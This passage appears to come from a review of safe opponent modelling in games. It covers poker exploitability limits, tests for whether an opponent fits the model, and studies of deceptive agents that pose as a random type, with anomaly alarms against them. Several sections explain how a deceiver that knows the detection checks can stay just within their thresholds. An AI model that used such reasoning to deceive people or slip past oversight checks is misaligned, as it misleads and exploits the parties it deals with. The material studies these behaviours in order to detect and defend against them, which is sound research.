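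They compared their method with several others against 24 scripted opponents. Half of the opponents made one or two serious mistakes, and the rest deviated slightly from equilibrium at every decision. The yes-or-no gate in the table plays an equilibrium policy, tests suspected weaknesses in a tenth of the hands, and switches to a full best response once the tests have proved profitable. Gains are averages over the last fifth of each match.

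| Method | Gain (chips a hand) | Highest exploitability of any policy played |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no gate | 0.034 | Not limited |
| Best response to the model in half of the hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Exact best response to the real opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

Li and Huang's method gained 6.2 times as much as the gate. Simple mixing gained slightly more than their method but could have lost almost 14 times its budget. A best response to a nearly perfect player exploits every tiny deviation without regard to risk, and an agent that plays it in half the hands takes on half its risk.

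The 6.2-fold figure overstates the method's advantage, because the gate was a weak competitor that lost to three opponents while it kept incurring losses from testing. A restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 gained 92% as much as the method and also stayed within the budget, though nothing guaranteed that it would. In a smaller test, fixing p at 0.7 led to an exploitability of 0.248, which is 65% above the budget. Checking removes the need to guess a safe p beforehand.

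Li and Huang also tried to trick the agent. One opponent computed a best response whenever the agent changed its policy. A second showed a large weakness, waited for the agent to exploit it, and then punished the new policy. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand to this second opponent, while a version without the budget lost 1.25. An adversary might pose as a person in the same way to an agent with a human model. A third opponent played an equilibrium policy for 400 hands before deviating. Li and Huang audited 36,000 hands against such opponents across three games and found no expected loss above the limit computed for the policy in use, within a small numerical tolerance. Since the limit follows from the definition of exploitability, the audit mainly shows that the program implements the method correctly.

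The budget applies to every hand, so an adversary that found the worst case could take up to 0.15 chips a hand for as long as the match lasted, or 1,500 chips in 10,000 hands. Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule prevents this by making the agent stop once its earlier profits are gone.

The method's safety also reduced its profits. It exploited only 13 of the 24 opponents and earned about 18% of what an exact best response would have. Small, widespread deviations are slow to confirm. Confirming a shift from 10% to 28% takes about 1,000 observations in the relevant group of situations, but a match of 800 hands provides only 40 to 155. In a larger version of Leduc, the agent confirmed no deviations within 800 hands, and within 5,000 hands it confirmed deviations by only 4 of 12 opponents. A model learned beforehand from human records might shorten this wait when the opponent is a person.

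### Where the limits stop working

Computing an agent's worst-case loss takes 3 milliseconds in Leduc poker, which has only 288 distinct decision points. The conventional method requires going through the whole game (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011, *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*), which is infeasible for a game as large as Go. Researchers can instead train an opponent to exploit the agent, but an agent that withstands one such opponent may still lose to the next, as KataGo did after each defence.

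Simplifying the game makes the calculation possible but weakens the result. Johanson and colleagues controlled exploitability only in their simplified Texas Hold'em, and they warn that the figure may differ in the full game. Other methods look a limited number of moves ahead and estimate the rest. In *Continual Depth-limited Responses*, the limit on exploitability grows with the errors in those estimates. The calculation grows with the square of the game's length, which is practical for poker but not for long games such as Stratego.

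An agent that looks only a few moves ahead and assumes perfect play after that will also miss some of its opponent's weaknesses. Milec and colleagues give the example of an opponent who always gives up a few moves after hearing "please let me win". Their method applies the opponent model to those later moves too, and it more than doubled winnings from opponents whose mistakes came late.

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* that the usual definition of safety is too strict for large games, because even a policy that doesn't try to exploit anyone is exploitable when it is too complex to compute exactly. This is a fair point about what is achievable, but it doesn't give an agent's owner a figure for the largest possible loss.

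The calculation also covers only the moves in the description of the game. Choosing rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability has an exploitability of 0, but an opponent who can read the agent's random number generator wins every round. In Roth and colleagues' experiments, language models had a similar advantage when they read their opponents' private instructions. A worst-case calculation would not have covered this unless someone had included reading the instructions among the possible moves.

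An unfamiliar aim is less of a problem. Milec and colleagues point out that an agent preparing for the worst case doesn't need to know what its opponent wants, since no opponent can hurt it more than one trying to minimise its payoff. The agent can therefore treat any game as zero-sum and compute the payoff it can guarantee.

Outside zero-sum games, though, that amount may be too low to be useful. In seven-player Diplomacy, an agent that prepares for the worst has to assume that the other six players cooperate perfectly against it, and presumably no policy could secure much of a score. In a stag hunt, such an agent never hunts the stag, so it gives up most of what it could earn with a willing partner.

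An agent gives up much less by limiting its losses when it can refuse bad outcomes without refusing good ones. In the coffee-bean negotiations, a seller that valued each bean at $4 could have rejected every price below $4. This rule would have required no model of the buyer, and it would have prevented any sale at a loss while still letting the seller accept any offer that benefited both sides. But a buyer could still have talked the price down to $4.01.

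## Can an agent notice that its opponent is outside its model?

An agent could trust its human model until it sees evidence that the model is wrong, and then switch to a fallback policy that doesn't rely on the model, instead of hedging from the start. This helps only if the agent notices the failure before it has lost too much.

### Why the likeliest hypothesis can still be wrong

The rock-paper-scissors agent had only two opponent types, "human" and "random", and it assigned almost all the probability to "random" when an adversary played scissors 80% of the time. Bayesian updating only compares the agent's types with each other, and "human" fitted the adversary's moves even worse than "random" did. Albrecht and Stone point out that an opponent model can receive all the probability and still be almost arbitrarily wrong, as long as it never gave zero probability to a move that the opponent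 made.

The agent can test one hypothesis at a time by calculating how often an opponent of that type would play at least as oddly as this one has. In 20 rounds, the adversary typically plays scissors 16 times. Some move would come up at least 16 times in about 1 match in 13,000 against a "random" opponent and about 1 in 3,000 against a "human" one. The agent can therefore reject both types after 20 rounds, when it is about 14 points down, and start playing all three moves with equal probability. It still won't know that rock would win 0.7 points a round, because rejecting both types doesn't give it a model of the adversary.

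Foster and Young, who proved that rational players can fail to learn to predict each other, later studied players who replace a hypothesis whenever it fails a test. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003), they show that such players are close to an equilibrium most of the time, even if they don't initially know each other's payoffs. These players are only almost rational, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result. The 2003 result also assumes that everyone follows the procedure, which an adversary doesn't have to do.

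A test can fail by rejecting a correct model, which is a false alarm, or by accepting a wrong one. An exact test of a human model would eventually raise a false alarm about almost everybody, because no individual plays exactly like the average person. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) uses a looser test, which rejects a belief only if the opponents' real policy seems to be more than a set distance from it. Increasing that distance lets an adversary differ more from the model without being detected.

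### Testing a model during play

Counting moves works for an opponent that plays the same mix every round. It can fail if the model predicts different probabilities each round. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, developed a test for this case:

1. After each of the opponent's moves, the agent scores how well the moves so far fit the probabilities that its model gave.
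2. At each point in the game, it also draws an imaginary move from the model. These moves build up into an imaginary match by an opponent that really follows the model.
3. It compares the scores of the real match with those of the imaginary one.
4. It draws more imaginary matches, typically 50, and compares each of them with the first. This shows how large a difference chance alone would produce.
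5. It fits a curve to these chance differences, and rejects the model if the curve's height at the real difference is less than 1% of its peak.

The curve is a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side, because chance differences are often lopsided early in a match. For an ordinary bell curve, the 1% rule corresponds to a difference of about three standard deviations, which would occur about once in 400 checks if the model were correct.

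Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used three scores. The first divides the probability of the opponent's actual move by the probability of the likeliest move. The second measures how close the actual move's probability is to that of a move drawn from the model. The third measures the overlap between the opponent's move frequencies and the average frequencies that the model predicted. In rock-paper-scissors, the long-run averages would be:

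| Score | Real "human" opponent, tested as "human" | Scissors player, tested as "human" | Real "random" opponent, tested as "random" | Scissors player, tested as "random" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.85 | 0.775 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0.952 | 0.958 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.53 |

The first two scores can never distinguish the scissors player from "random", because "random" gives every move the same probability. The third score can do so easily, but it did very badly on its own in Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's first experiments, where the opponents used new random probabilities every round and so all played each move about equally often in the long run.

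Those experiments covered 1,000 matches of 10,000 rounds each, and the model was correct in half of the matches. With most combinations of scores, the test was right in close to 100% of rounds, even when the opponent had 20 possible moves. Each update took less than 10 milliseconds.

The test did less well against opponents that reacted to the agent's moves. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tried it in 78 games, each with two possible moves per player, against three kinds of adaptive opponent, including decision trees and neural networks. It generally accepted correct models but rejected wrong ones only some of the time. A decision tree may have branches that the opponent follows only after particular moves by the agent. If the agent never makes those moves, it can't discover that its model of those branches is wrong.

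Having the agent play at random exposed more of the opponent's behaviour and improved the results considerably, especially for decision trees. Real agents can seldom risk playing at random. Albrecht and Stone add that exploratory moves can change the other agent's behaviour in unintended ways, and that any long-term harm from them is unknown beforehand. An adversary that imitates people until the agent makes a large commitment would pass this test in every round before then.

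These accuracy figures are also the share of rounds in which the verdict is correct. An agent that permanently abandons its model after the first rejection must meet a stricter requirement, because its chance of ever raising a false alarm has to be low. Li and Huang's deviation tests for poker meet this requirement under their statistical assumptions, but need many more hands to confirm a deviation.

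### A sender who passes for random

An adversary that knows how its victim reasons can choose its moves to support a false hypothesis. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) simulates this in a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, in steps of 10%. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

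The receiver believes that it faces one of three types of sender. One makes offers at random. The other two start with offers close to zero and raise them after a refusal. One of these wants to keep at least 10% of the money, and the other at least 50%. The receiver can get better offers from these two by refusing bad ones, but refusing a random sender only loses it money, so it accepts whatever a random sender offers.

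The real sender can simulate all of this. It opens with a fairly high offer, which the two self-interested types would hardly ever make, and the receiver becomes convinced that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver still believes they are random, because a random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with equal probability, so a run of low offers is as likely as any other sequence. The catch-all type "something else" had the same flaw.

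Suppose the sender offers 60% once and then 10% eleven times. The receiver expected about 6 units in total from a random sender but gets 1.7. The sender keeps 10.3, about 70% more than the receiver expected. In Alon and colleagues' simulations, senders kept an average of 40% to 70% more than expected, depending on how much they wanted for themselves.

### Can a shallow agent represent a deeper one?

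The receiver models the sender as an agent that does not model the receiver. The sender does model the receiver, including the receiver's model of the sender, so the sender has the greater reasoning depth. Alon and colleagues argue that no agent with limited depth can correctly represent a deeper one. To do so, the receiver would have to model the sender's model of the receiver, which would include the model the receiver is trying to build. Hierarchical theories avoid this circularity by letting each agent model only shallower agents.

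The framework in *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) has a similar limit. An agent may believe that another is more sophisticated, but it can't construct reasoning deeper than its own capacity allows. It can therefore know that it is outmatched without knowing what its opponent will do.

This is a limit of agents built as finite hierarchies. The agents that Leike and colleagues designed can represent others exactly like themselves, but only with an oracle that nobody can build. A shallow agent can also learn how a deeper opponent behaves without following its reasoning. For example, if the receiver's list had included a fourth type, "starts high, then cuts its offers", it would have recognised this deception, although a sender who knew about the fourth type could have looked for another deception.

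Language models may reason deeper than people do in some games. Albrecht and Stone describe a model, fitted to a large collection of human play, in which people reason 1.5 levels deep on average. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) reports tests at depths up to 10. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell one level short when the target depth was above 4, while Google's Gemma 4 tended to fail only at depths 9 and 10.

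Deeper reasoning doesn't always help, however. Albrecht and Stone also describe experiments with artificial agents in repeated rock-paper-scissors and negotiation, in which reasoning beyond level 2 brought no significant benefit. The ultimatum sender needed to reason only one level deeper than its victim and have accurate knowledge of the types the victim considered.

### An alarm and a fallback

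In Alon and colleagues' remedy, the receiver looks for signs that none of its types fits the sender, without trying to work out what the sender is doing. After every round, the receiver runs two checks on each type.

The first test is whether the offers look typical of that type. The receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers from the type and compresses each with gzip, a file-compression program that shrinks repetitive sequences more than varied ones. If the real sequence compresses much better or worse than most of the simulated ones, the type fails the test.

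The second check compares the receiver's total reward with the totals from simulated games against that type. If the real total is unusually low or high, the type fails the check. A sender may be able to disguise its offers, but it can't take more than its expected share of the money without lowering the receiver's total.

If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once no type is left, the receiver switches to its fallback policy. In zero-sum games this is minimax, the policy with the best worst case. In mixed-motive games it is a grim trigger, a policy of rejecting every later offer.

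Refusal costs the receiver money too, but a sender who can simulate the receiver will anticipate it and has a reason to make better offers. In two illustrated versions of the game, the deceivers still posed as random, but they had to vary their offers and give the receiver more. In one version, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

The zero-sum fallback is less destructive. In Alon and colleagues' second game, one player picks a row of a payoff table and the other picks a column. There are two possible tables, and only the row player may know which is in use. In the first table, these are the row player's points, which the column player loses:

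| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |

In the second table, the left column is worth 0 to the row player and the middle column 4, so a column player who mistakes the first table for the second will choose left and lose 4. A deceptive row player causes this mistake by first playing bottom, as an honest player would with the second table. A deeper column player recognises the trick and chooses right, which makes the row player lose 2 each time. The row player can't represent this opponent, but it can notice that the moves don't fit any column player it knows. It then switches to top, where its worst result is 0. The column player's best reply is middle, which gives both players 0, the value of the game.

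*AVCORP* (2026) describes a system for detecting deception in conversations. It is based on the view that a deceiver reasons one level above its target, so a detector has to reason at that level too and consider what the other party wants it to believe, and why. The ultimatum simulations show that an agent can sometimes have good reason to suspect something is wrong without reasoning this way. But it then doesn't know the cause, so it has to use the same blunt response in every case.

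### What false alarms cost

Alon and colleagues tested the ultimatum alarm with five levels of strictness for each check, for a total of 25 settings. They report 50 runs per setting, although the caption of the main results figure gives 20.

| Sender | Receiver's average reward a round, with the alarm |
|---|---|
| Genuinely random | About 0.4 at loose settings, much less at strict ones |
| Deceiver that wants at least 10% | Above 0.1 at most settings, and about 0.2 at the best |
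| Deceiver that wants at least 50% | Above 0.1 only at the loosest setting |

Without the alarm, the receiver would expect 0.5 per round from a random sender. The probability of a false alarm against such a sender was below one half only when both checks were at their loosest, and was almost 1 at strict settings. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism is too aggressive.

This is unsurprising given how the checks work. At one of the loosest settings, the total reward must lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulated totals, so a random sender fails 20% of single checks. If the range runs from the 30th to the 70th percentile, it fails 60%. The receiver checks after every round and permanently rules out any type that fails once.

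The benefit is also less clear than the table suggests. Alon and colleagues compare the receiver's results with a "sucker payoff" of 0.1 a round, and by that measure the best setting gains 0.1 a round against the less demanding deceiver. Even loose settings lose about 0.1 against a random sender, so deceivers would have to make up at least half of these partners for the alarm's gains to cover its losses. But if that deceiver keeps 40% more than the half the receiver expects, the receiver gets about 0.3 a round without the alarm, which is more than it gets with it. Alon and colleagues report that some settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half compared with having no alarm. The gap between the two players shrinks partly because both earn less.

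Permanent refusal also deters only a sender who can predict it. A random sender doesn't respond to the threat, and neither would an unfamiliar program that has no model of the receiver. Alon and colleagues assume that an opponent might fail to fit the receiver's model only because of its reasoning depth, so they treat every alarm as a sign that a cleverer agent may be at work. In practice, the alarm may also go off because the receiver has the wrong probabilities for a familiar type or because the other agent made a mistake. DORA's orders in Diplomacy would look just as strange to an agent trained on people, although they involve no deception. An unusually generous partner can also set off the alarm, because the reward check rejects totals that are too high as well as too low.

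Alon and colleagues suggest some softer responses. The agent could attach a degree of confidence to its alarm or, if the players can talk, give a warning before it retaliates. It could also put more effort into modelling the opponent, though they warn that this could turn into an arms race that uses a lot of resources. Piche and colleagues' bargaining agents already retaliated more flexibly, since they could resume cooperating when the opponent treated them better.

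### A deceiver who knows the test

In Alon and colleagues' model, the deceiver knows exactly how the alarm works, so it can simulate the checks and stay just within their limits. But it can't gain by behaving exactly like the type it imitates, because the receiver already plays a best response to that type. To gain, it has to deviate somewhere, and the checks limit how far it can deviate.

This limit can be estimated for the reward check alone. A random sender gives away an average of 6 units over 12 rounds, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the alarm goes off below the 10th percentile, a deceiver must leave the receiver about 4.6 units to avoid triggering it. The deceiver then keeps about 23% more than the receiver expected, compared with 70% in the earlier example. With a more lenient threshold of three standard deviations below average, a random sender would rarely be punished,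 but a deceiver could keep about 55% more. This threshold would still have caught the original deception, in which the receiver got only 1.7 units.

The longer the game, the smaller the percentage a deceiver can take beyond what is expected without being noticed, because chance differences grow only with the square root of the number of rounds. Over 1,200 rounds, a 10th-percentile threshold would leave it only about 2.3% more than expected. Its total gain would be ten times as large as in 12 rounds, but spread over a hundred times as many rounds. Detection therefore works best against an opponent that needs many rounds to profit.

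In the simulations, the less demanding deceiver stayed inside the limits until that would have required offers that no longer benefited it, and then it set off the alarm. The more demanding one kept playing only when both checks were loose.

In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024), an earlier version of the work, Alon and colleagues concede that an agent that reasons more deeply than its victim can manipulate the fallback policy too, although they expect it to have less freedom to do so. For example, a competitor could profit by imitating a seller and behaving suspiciously, so that a shopping agent refuses to deal with that seller.

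### When one encounter is enough

An agent can hardly ever tell from the first offer in the ultimatum game that its opponent is outside its model. A random sender makes each possible offer with probability 1 in 11, so no single offer is unlikely enough to reject that type at the 1% level. A longer history doesn't help either if the adversary behaves normally until the one move that matters. Alon and colleagues mention this kind of last-minute betrayal and suggest that an agent should guard against it, but their mechanism has no way to do so.

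A longer trial period makes it more expensive for a dishonest supplier to look reliable. Suppose the supplier gives up $10 on each of 20 small orders. It has given up $200 in total, so it makes a profit if it takes payment for a 21st order of more than $200 and delivers nothing. A buyer can remove that profit by keeping each new order below the total the supplier has already given up. This resembles Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule of risking only what the opponent has lost through mistakes. But it is slow, and it doesn't deter a supplier who wants to harm the buyer even at a loss.

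If the first encounter could be ruinous, the agent's policy before it has any evidence matters more than how well it detects that its model is wrong. Alon and colleagues' receiver trusts its model until the model fails. By contrast, the agent in *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) starts with an equilibrium policy and watches the opponent for a set number of rounds. It then tests whether the opponent's move frequencies match equilibrium play and whether its moves are independent, and tries to exploit the opponent only if it fails either test. The second test could expose an opponent that cycles through rock, paper and scissors. If the agent fails to detect a difference, it misses a chance to profit but takes no extra risk. An agent with a human model could start cautiously in the same way, though an adversary could still imitate a person during the trial rounds.

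Engineers who build autonomous machines have another method, which doesn't require them to recognise what has gone wrong. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a system by Musau and colleagues that calculates which states a machine could reach within a short time. If any of them is unsafe, a separate safety controller takes over. A purchasing agent could likewise work out the worst result of a contract and refer the decision to a person if its owner couldn't afford the loss. This check would apply equally to honest and dishonest sellers, so a dishonest seller could not avoid it by appearing honest. However, it would cover only the consequences that the agent knows are possible, and the agent must run it before signing, because no fallback policy can recover money already sent.
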